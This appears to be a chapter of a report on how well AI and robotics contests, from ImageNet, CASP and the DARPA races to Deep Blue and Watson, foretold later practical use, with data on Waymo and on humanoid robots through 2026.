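The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 15.3% with a program now known as AlexNet, while the runner-up had 26.2%. AlexNet cut the previous year's best error rate by two-fifths, compared with a fall of about a twelfth the year before. The test had roughly 100,000 photographs, about 100 per category, so the standard error of AlexNet's score was only about 0.1 percentage points, and luck could not explain its lead. By 2015 the best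 error rate was 3.57%.

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network. It learned small filters, applied them across the whole picture, and combined their outputs in successive layers to recognise edges, then textures and parts, then objects. Most of its rivals relied on hand-designed features. Researchers had used convolutional networks since the 1980s, but the Toronto team had fast graphics processors and far more labelled data than earlier researchers. Escalante and Kruchinina describe the contest as a catalyst and test bed for these methods, but do not credit it with inventing them.

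The method reached the public in about seven months. In March 2013 Google bought the small company the three researchers had founded, and in May it launched a feature that used a similar network to search users' own photographs. Google's engineers had started with about 2,000 categories and launched with the 1,100 that the network labelled most precisely. The network didn't need to be reliable on everything, because the engineers could discard the other categories and a wrong photograph among search results does little harm.

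ImageNet was much better at ranking methods than at predicting how accurate they would be on other images. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a team that collected a new test set using the original procedure. Models performed 11 to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same. Rankings also held up on several other image collections, even when scores dropped a lot. Some of the scoring was odd. If a photograph is labelled "miniature schnauzer", the five guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as correct, while standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign count as wrong, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting on a street. Dog breeds made up 120 of the 1,000 categories.

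To keep the labels secret, the organisers also had to enforce limits on submissions. In 2015 they barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year. The rules allowed two submissions a week, but the team had used extra accounts to check about 200 versions of its program against the labels.

### CASP and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists wanted to calculate it from the order of the amino acids. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, has tested attempts to do this every two years since 1994.

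For each round, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have recently measured, or soon will, but have not yet published. Entrants receive only the sequences and have a few weeks at most to predict the shapes. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. Entrants cannot look up the answers or tune a program to them. Every round also uses new proteins, so entrants cannot gradually adapt their programs to the test as they can with a fixed benchmark.

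The main score gives credit for a partly correct shape. The assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and calculate

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold. In the hardest category, where entrants have no known related protein whose shape they can copy, AlphaFold predicted 24 of 43 targets to high accuracy, compared with 14 for the next-best entrant. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all targets, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement. The best median score in the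 hardest category had been roughly 40 or lower in every round from 2006 to 2016. AlphaFold broke that trend in both years, with medians of nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

Earlier CASP results had given some indication of which approach would succeed. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so related proteins contain clues about which parts are close together. Other groups were already applying neural networks to these clues, and the best group's share of correct contact predictions rose from about 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. The 2018 AlphaFold used a network to estimate distances between amino acids and then searched for a shape that fitted them. The 2020 version kept the general approach but used a new design that produced the positions directly, so someone who had copied the 2018 winner in detail would have needed to start again.

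Andrei Lupas, a biologist and one of the 2020 assessors, had a group that had failed for about ten years to interpret its X-ray data from a protein. During the competition, the group used AlphaFold's prediction to work out the structure in half an hour. DeepMind published the program in July 2021, less than eight months after the results. It also released about 350,000 predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute, and a year later the collection had more than 200 million. Biologists now routinely use these predictions to plan experiments and interpret measurements, though they still need experiments to see how a protein moves or to confirm how a drug binds to it. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it the first Nobel for research driven by a benchmark.

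### What the better guides had in common

| | Loebner Prize | Winograd contest | ImageNet | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the test material new to entrants? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the score measure? | Rank among that year's entries | Share of correct answers | Error rate | Closeness to the true shape |
| How many rounds? | Yearly, 1991–2019 | One | Yearly, 2010–2017 | Every two years since 1994 |
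| What could programs learn from? | No official data | A few hundred examples | Over a million labelled photographs | A public archive of measured structures |
| How close was the task to a real use? | Distant | Distant | Close to photo search | The scientists' own problem |

All four contests used hidden tests, so hidden tests can't explain why only some of them picked out methods that later succeeded. Repetition alone can't explain it either, because the Loebner Prize had more rounds than ImageNet and CASP combined.

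Graded scores are a better explanation, provided that a rough version of the right method can beat a polished version of the wrong one. AlexNet still got more than one photograph in seven wrong, but its lead was obvious. A Turing test can fail to reveal a better technology. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4o with the short instruction did no better than ELIZA, although it was far more capable at almost everything else. The Winograd contest had a numerical score, but nearly every entry was close to chance, so the results gave little indication of which approach to pursue.

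Training data also mattered, because all the methods that later succeeded learned from examples. Kocijan and colleagues provided no training set because they saw no point in a program trained only to solve Winograd schemas. That was reasonable for a test, but it made the contest poorly suited to showing what a learning program could do.

When a competition's task is close to its intended use, less work remains to make the result useful. Google could turn an image classifier into a search feature in months, and biologists could use CASP predictions directly. Nobody needed a program that could do the task in the 1991 Loebner Prize, which was to pass for human in a seven-minute chat on a single topic, such as dry martinis.

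Four contests with known outcomes can suggest these explanations but cannot test them, and there are counterexamples. The DARPA language tests that Shieber criticised had hidden material, numerical scores and repeated rounds, yet entrants gradually turned to shortcuts. The Netflix Prize had hidden ratings, a precise score and a task taken from the company's business, yet Netflix did not use the winning ensemble.

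## Did races for driverless cars and robots foretell machines at work?

DARPA's last race for driverless cars was in 2007, and the public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020. The races showed that cars could drive themselves, but gave little idea of how long it would take to make driverless cars useful. Robot contests have a more mixed record.

Races like these give weaker evidence than ImageNet or CASP did, because the result often depends on one attempt. A computer can score a program on 100,000 photographs overnight, but each vehicle run takes hours, requires a closed course, and may end in a crash.

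### The desert and the mock town

DARPA wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers in supply convoys. In March 2004, 15 finalists left Barstow, California, to cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours for a prize of $1 million (DARPA, 2014). Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, about 7.5 miles, or 5% of the way, and nobody won the prize.

The next day DARPA announced a second race, with a $2 million prize. In October 2005, 19 months after the first race, five of 23 finalists completed a 132-mile course in Nevada, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of about 19 miles an hour. All but one of the 23 went further than Sandstorm had in 2004. The first race's results were a poor guide to how soon driverless cars would be able to finish such a course.

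Stanley's engineers decided early on that better software mattered more than a better vehicle. Smithsonian magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology* describes how the car learned to recognise a road. Five roof-mounted lidar units, which measure distance with laser pulses, mapped the ground just ahead and showed which parts were smooth enough to drive on. The software recorded how those parts looked in the camera image, then searched the rest of the image for similar ground. This let the car detect usable road beyond the range of its lasers and drive faster than the lasers alone would have allowed.

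The desert course left out most of what makes driving hard. It had no oncoming traffic, junctions, cyclists or pedestrians. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of closely spaced GPS points with a speed limit for every stretch, so the car only had to stay on the route and avoid fixed obstacles.

DARPA held the 2007 Urban Challenge in a mock town on a disused air force base in Victorville, California. New Equipment Digest (2017) reports that 11 of 89 teams reached the final, where they shared the streets with roughly 30 cars driven by people. The driverless cars had to cross junctions, park, and follow California's traffic rules over about 60 miles. Six finished, including Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, which took just over four hours and won $2 million.

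The mock town was closer to real driving, but it had no traffic lights or fast roads, and its only pedestrians were dummies. Teams received a digital map in advance, with the lanes and stop signs marked. The final lasted one day, in daylight and dry weather. Even so, the organisers had disqualified about half the field by mid-morning. The cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, but both finished. Boss, the eventual winner, almost failed to start because a giant video screen was interfering with its GPS. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, solved the problem by cutting the power to the screen.

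Work on driverless cars had made some progress before the races, although Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, told Smithsonian that it had led nowhere. In its first public run in the 1980s, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle covered about a kilometre in under 18 minutes (Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske, 2024, *Challenges as catalysts*). DARPA ended that project in 1988, amid complaints that preparing for demonstrations had crowded out the research. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States, although its passengers worked the pedals. The races were a further advance because the vehicles drove with nobody on board to help. But there was no series of yearly scores before 2004, so it is hard to say whether the 2005 result was ahead of the trend.

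### From the races to Google

Google co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch the 2007 final. Two years later he asked Thrun to start a driverless-car project at Google, and Thrun's first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. They included Chris Urmson, who had led the Boss team, and Dmitri Dolgov. Google turned the project into a company, Waymo, in 2016, and Dolgov later became its co-chief executive. Other veterans of the races founded or led Aurora, Argo AI, Nuro and Zoox.

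Much of the technology also carried over. Urmson said in 2017 that driverless cars still used much of what was on Boss, including lidar. The software changed more. Waymo's cars now recognise other road users with neural networks, which succeeded at ImageNet five years after the last DARPA race.

Since 2020, Waymo has run its own yearly contests. It publishes recordings from its cars and invites outside researchers to compete on narrow problems in perception and prediction. Hind and colleagues see this as a change from grand public goals to small, measurable improvements that suit one company's needs.

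The movement of people makes a stronger case for these races than for most prizes. Larry Burns, who headed research at General Motors at the time, recalled that car-company chiefs expected the technology between 2030 and 2040. He thought Google's founders had brought it forward by at least a decade. But he was a consultant to Waymo when he said this, and he was crediting Google's money, which might have gone into driverless cars even without the races. DARPA concedes that the effect of its challenges is hard to quantify. Its 2007 race cost about $30 million in total, so even a small contribution to the later industry could have justified the expense.

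### Missed launch dates

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could experience driverless cars within five years. Urmson predicted that the cars would arrive before his son was old enough for a driving licence. His son was 14 in 2017, so the deadline was about 2019. Waymo missed it by about a year, even counting a service that covered only part of one city.

Others missed by much more. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis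 in 2024, the year after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Bryan Salesky, who led the software work on Boss and then ran Argo AI, dismissed the idea in 2017 that driverless cars would be common within a few years. Urmson explained the delay by saying that it is comparatively easy to build a car that mostly works, but very hard to build one that works all the time in every situation. A few hundred miles of racing was too little to measure how often a car would make a rare and dangerous mistake.

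### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo opened its first public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 they exceeded half a million.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates for human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected for human drivers. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

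The estimate for human drivers is adjusted upward because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to roughly 74%, which is still large. The advantage also depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, including those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind.

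The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result in an independent analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding incidents too minor for a person to report. They found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but a small sample from Austin showed 4% more crashes. The institute relied on mileage that Waymo volunteered, because no rule requires companies to publish it. Other companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates the same way.

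These results apply only where Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drive on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles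 County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its service on city streets continued.

### How long was the lag?

The answer depends on what counts as arrival.

| What counts as arrival | When it happened | Closest race | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks working on closed mine roads | 2008 | Desert, 2005 | About 2 years |
| Public rides with nobody at the wheel in one city | 2020 | Mock town, 2007 | 13 years |
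| The same service in four cities | 2024 | Mock town, 2007 | 17 years |
| Freeway rides for the public | 2025, paused in November 2026 | Mock town, 2007 | 18 years |
| More than half a million rides a week | By November 2026 | Mock town, 2007 | 19 years |
| Driving wherever a competent person could | Not yet | Mock town, 2007 | More than 19 years |
| Routine military convoys over unmapped ground | Not yet | Desert, 2005 | More than 21 years |

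Driverless mine trucks work in conditions more like the desert race than driverless taxis do, since they follow a set route on unpaved ground, away from the public. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put them to work at a Chilean copper mine in early 2008. It had started developing them before Stanley won the race, so the short time between the win and the trucks' deployment is not evidence that the race helped.

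DARPA's original goal, driverless military vehicles, is the furthest from being met. The agency still has a research programme, RACER, for vehicles that can cross rough country without a map. Driverless taxis came first because companies could limit them to well-mapped streets in cities with mild weather and add new areas gradually, while an army has less choice about where it drives.

In 2007, 13 years would have been a reasonable forecast for the first driverless car service, but a poor one for a car that could replace a human driver anywhere. The heads of car companies who expected the technology between 2030 and 2040 were too pessimistic about the first service but may still be right about widespread use.

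### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed to reach. DARPA responded with a contest for robots that could work in buildings designed for people. At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, each of the 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks. The robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or uneven ground, and climb stairs.

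The robots depended on operators in another building, who directed them over a radio link. Once a robot was indoors, DARPA interrupted the link for up to 30 seconds at a time, and the robot had to continue by itself or stand still. Each team had one run on each of two days and kept the better score.

Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds and earned $2 million. Its designers had put wheels on its lower legs, so it could kneel and roll on flat floors. Many rivals fell while walking, opening the door or climbing out of the vehicle, and videos of the falls became better known than the winning run.

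The course had no smoke, darkness or radiation, and teams could practise nearly everything on replicas at home. More than 11 years later, rescue services still do not routinely send humanoid robots into damaged buildings. At Fukushima, engineers have used tracked machines, drones, remote-controlled arms and Spot, a four-legged robot. These machines suit the job better than humanoids because they don't fall as easily and few of the tasks require a human shape.

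As with the car races, some participants went on to start companies, but the scores were a poor guide to which companies would matter. The top-scoring robot at the 2013 preliminary trials came from Schaft, a Japanese company that Google had just bought. Google withdrew the robot from the contest, and Google's parent company closed Schaft in 2018. NASA's Valkyrie robot scored zero at the same trials, but some of its engineers later founded Apptronik, a Texas company whose humanoid robots Mercedes-Benz was testing in its factories in 2026.

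### Amazon's Picking Challenge

Amazon set a less spectacular problem in 2015. It already had thousands of wheeled robots that carried shelves to its warehouse workers, but people still had to take the products off the shelves. In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, held in Seattle that May, each robot had 20 minutes to find 12 named products in the bins of a shelf and move them to a container.

The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of the 12 products with a suction cup attached to a vacuum cleaner, and received $20,000. Its rate was 30 products an hour, with one failure in six. The organisers estimated that a person doing a harder version of the job could handle about 400 an hour. In 2016 a team from Delft reached about 100 an hour with the same failure rate, using a neural network to recognise the products. In the last contest, in 2017, the teams had first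 seen half the products less than an hour before.

If the speed had kept tripling every year, robots would have overtaken people in 2018. By early 2020, a robot from the start-up Covariant was picking electrical supplies at a warehouse near Berlin. Amazon presented its own picking arm, Sparrow, in 2022 and said it could handle about 65% of the company's products, but it took them from open containers. Amazon's Vulcan robot, announced in 2025, can work with the crowded fabric shelves that the company's warehouse workers use. It senses how hard it is pushing, so it can slide one product past another without crushing either. Amazon's engineers reported that the version that puts products away had done so more than 500,000 times at about human speed.

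The lag was therefore about five years for a simpler version of the task and ten for Amazon's own shelves. Suction and neural networks carried over from the contest, while the sense of touch was added later. The contest was a better guide than the Robotics Challenge to where robots would be used, because Amazon based the task on a job it already paid people to do. It also allowed a direct comparison with a human worker, who in 2015 was about 13 times as fast as the best robot. Videos of the Robotics Challenge in Pomona could not show how the robots' speed compared with that of human rescuers.

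### The Beijing half-marathon

In April 2025 the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a government agency, held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. Six of the 21 robots finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. It followed a signal from a person running ahead of it, fell once and needed three battery changes.

A year later, more than 100 robots took part, and Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Its average speed was about 25 kilometres an hour, compared with 8 for the 2025 winner. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes and 20 seconds. AI researchers had tried to forecast a similar feat in a 2016 survey.

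Associated Press (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots navigated the course autonomously, while people steered the rest by remote control. A remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, crossed the line before Lightning, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. Lightning still won because the scoring penalised remote-controlled robots to reward autonomous navigation. The penalty must have added at least 2 minutes and 7 seconds to the faster robot's time to leave Lightning in first place. The two runners-up were also autonomous and finished in about 51 and 53 minutes. If they too ranked ahead of the remote-controlled robot, the penalty was nearly five minutes, or about a tenth of that robot's time.

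Even the winning robot needed bystanders to help it up after it hit a barricade near the end of the race and fell. A person could have got up without help, but a delivery robot that fell while working alone at night would have had nobody to help it.

The improvement in one year is still remarkable, but much of it came from hardware. Honor's engineers built Lightning with legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system that stops the motors from overheating. One engineer suggested that the cooling and the sturdier structure might later be useful in industry. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thought the result reflected China's skill in manufacturing robots more than any scientific advance, and doubted that being able to run would easily make robots more useful at work.

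His doubt is reasonable. A runner repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times on a smooth road, while most paid work for a humanoid involves handling objects that vary in shape, weight and how they must be gripped. Employers don't need a robot that can run 21 kilometres, so there is no obvious product with which to measure the lag between the race and commercial use.

### What humanoids could do by the end of 2026

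Manufacturers have begun to ship humanoids in large numbers. The research firm Omdia estimates that two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025, according to the Associated Press. But sales are weak evidence that the robots do useful work, since many of Unitree's humanoids have gone to researchers and teachers.

A few robots have done regular factory and warehouse jobs. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months. They ran for about 1,250 hours, loading about 72 parts an hour. Agility Robotics said in the same month that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024, or roughly 200 a day. Both companies were describing their own products, and both jobs consist of one repeated movement.

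The Mercedes-Benz trial was similar. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable of its type. The model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used it on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in sorted containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model tracked the overall job. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate but did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

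Without those figures, it is hard to judge how close the robot is to replacing a worker. If 96% is the rate for each part and failures are independent, a container of ten parts would be fully correct about two-thirds of the time. That could be good enough if a person is nearby to correct mistakes, but not if a missing bracket stops the line. The trial shows more than a laboratory video would, because it used real parts and production lines.

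Robots were much less reliable at harder manual tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an earlier model, which DeepMind had released in July, as able to control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. Apollo, a humanoid with five-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but its success rate was only 36% for screwing one in and 32% for using a dustpan (Humanoid.guide, *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*). Robot arms with simple grippers did better, at 74% for general picking and placing and 90% for precise insertion.

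A test with published trials gives a fuller picture than any of the company demonstrations. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The firm gave each model five practice runs per task, let it keep the notes and code it wrote, and then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

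OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every test of navigation, the skill that a race measures. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. The simulation may be easier or harder than a real kitchen, so the ranking of tasks by difficulty is more informative than the exact scores.

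Tests on real robots show rapid improvement. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the company XDOF tested models on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. With 480 attempts per model, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

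Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that sells robot evaluations, found the same pattern across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models ranked first and second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Because the technical approach has changed again, the long lags after the DARPA contests are a less certain guide to what comes next. If the recent pace continues, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short record for that forecast, and Playground adds that the robots are still slow.

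## Did victories over human champions foretell useful machines?

Nine years after Deep Blue won at chess, a program on an ordinary server could beat the world champion. In Go, the same progress took about two years. Useful products have followed such victories much less reliably. IBM spent more than ten years trying to build a medical business around its quiz champion, Watson, and then sold most of that business.

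Games are easier to score than robots at work because the rules decide who won, but it is harder to tell what a win foretells. It may foretell any of three developments, each of which can happen without the others: ordinary players may soon have programs as strong as the winning one, the winning program's maker may find uses for it outside the game, or its methods may later solve other problems.

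### Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize for the first program to defeat a reigning world chess champion (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). One of the smaller awards, worth $10,000, went in 1989 to five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University for Deep Thought, the first machine of international master standard, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. IBM hired part of the team to build a successor.

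Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in a two-game match in 1989. Plaat (1997) says in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the team then spent seven years preparing for another match. Deep Blue lost that match 4–2 in February 1996, but won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, three draws and a loss. Three of its designers shared the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. The prize was small compared with eight years of IBM salaries, so it probably served more as recognition of progress than as a cause of it.

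In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe a machine with 30 general-purpose processors, from a line of supercomputers that IBM already sold, and 480 chips that the team had designed only for chess. The processors explored the first few moves of each possible continuation and the chips explored the last few. The machine examined 126 million positions a second on average. In three minutes it could check every line of play about 12 single moves deep, and it followed forcing lines much further. The chips scored the resulting positions on some 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure. Between the two matches the designers spent most of their time on the scoring, with help from grandmasters, because they thought the search was already good enough.

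Six games are too few to show who was stronger. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. Deep Blue's 58% corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. But the standard error of that percentage is about 15 points, so Deep Blue could easily have been the weaker player. Kasparov also had almost none of the new machine's games to study, while IBM had his whole career. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that he had thought a draw the most likely result. IBM refused a rematch because it felt it had achieved its goal.

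The date of Deep Blue's victory was not much of a surprise to anyone who followed computer chess ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the 1980s by playing them against one another on standard hardware. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, found no year between 1984 and 2018 in which the best rating on the association's list jumped by ten years of normal progress. The biggest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and coincided with a move to faster test computers. Deep Blue never appeared on the list. The group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the best human rating was 2851. That date is approximate, because a scale based on games between programs need not match the human one.

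Experts' guesses were less accurate than the ratings. Campbell recalls that when IBM hired his group, they thought a win was a few years off, while other researchers thought it was decades away. In 1988, the computer scientist Raj Reddy included a champion chess machine in a list of challenges for the next thirty years. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, notes that it took less than ten.

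Strong chess then spread to cheaper machines. In matches in 2002 and 2003, Kasparov and his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, could only draw with programs running on commercial computers. Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006, according to *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006), from FIDE, the international chess federation. ChessBase (2006) describes an unusual concession that let Kramnik see the moves and statistics in Deep Fritz's library of prepared openings while the program was still playing from it. In the second game, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in a position that was otherwise drawn, so the score slightly overstates the program's advantage.

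Deep Fritz searched about 9.5 million positions a second, according to ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*. That is a thirteenth of Deep Blue's average, so better software had made up for much of the slower search. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a handheld computer, won a tournament that included grandmasters. It scored 9½ out of 10, a performance rating of 2938, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). ChessBase was selling the program, and the rating is imprecise, since one more draw would have lowered it by about 130 points. Still, the lag from Deep Blue to ordinary use was nine years at most for a server and about twelve for a handheld device.

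Chess players used these programs as opponents and for analysis and training. Claims about wider uses are much weaker. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, credits the machine with advances in financial modelling, data mining and drug discovery, but gives no figures. The supercomputer inside Deep Blue was on sale before the match, and the new chips added to it could only play chess. Campbell said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that even a small change to the rules would have sent the team "back to the drawing board".

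### Watson on Jeopardy!

IBM's next public contest, on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, was closer to something people would pay for. The show's clues cover almost any subject and are full of puns and indirect references. In February 2011, IBM's Watson system played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

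Watson had no internet connection, and the producers left out clues that depended on pictures or sound. It received each clue as text when the other contestants could see it, and it had to press a real button. Watson still had an advantage because it could react to the signal to press faster than a person. Champions know the answers to most clues, so games between them depend heavily on who presses first.

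The program worked in stages. It first analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a city or a novelist. It then searched its stored text, about 200 million pages, and drew up a list of possible answers, often hundreds of them. For each candidate it looked for supporting passages, which more than a hundred small scoring programs graded. One might check whether the dates fitted, another whether the candidate was the right kind of thing. Watson combined the grades *x*₁ to *x*ₙ into a confidence,

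1/(1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)),

using weights *w* that it had learned from old clues with known answers. It pressed the button only if its best candidate scored high enough.

One mistake shows both the strength and the weakness of this design. The last clue of the first game, in the category of US cities, was about a city whose two largest airports have names from the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago, but its confidence was very low and it had bet only $947.

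Watson's *Jeopardy!* win followed years of steady improvement. In 2007, IBM tried an existing question-answering program on the show's clues, and it got about 13% right. A team of about 20 people then spent roughly four years adding scoring programs and testing each change on thousands of old clues. IBM tracked the improvement on a graph, while outsiders saw only the three evenings of television.

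### Watson in hospitals

Within days of the broadcast, IBM announced plans for a medical version of Watson with the speech-recognition company Nuance, and the partners expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. The system was meant to read a patient's records and the medical literature, then rank possible diagnoses or treatments as Watson had ranked quiz answers.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began one of the largest Watson projects in 2012. University auditors later found that it had spent $62 million on a system that doctors had never used to treat patients. The system also did not work with the electronic records software that MD Anderson had since adopted. The auditors did not assess how good its advice was. In 2017 Campbell was still telling Scientific American that Watson was performing business tasks such as analysing radiology images and sharing the information with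 doctors.

Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, reached hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM had trained the product largely on a small number of invented patients, whose treatments Sloan Kettering's doctors had chosen. In one test case, it suggested treating a severely bleeding patient with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said this happened during testing and harmed nobody.

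Published studies mostly measured how often the product agreed with local doctors. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, it agreed in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, up from 73% before the doctors reconsidered the cases where they had disagreed with it. At a South Korean hospital it agreed in only 49% of 656 colon cancer cases. Neither result shows whether patients did better. A program that always agrees with doctors adds little to their decisions, and when it disagrees, somebody has to find out who was right. Some disagreements reflected local guidelines, patients' ages or what insurers would pay for.

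These difficulties did not arise in the quiz. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, usually one already written down somewhere, and the programmers had thousands of past clues and answers to train the system on. In medicine, a patient's history is scattered through inconsistent notes, experts disagree about the best treatment, and it may take years to learn whether a choice was right.

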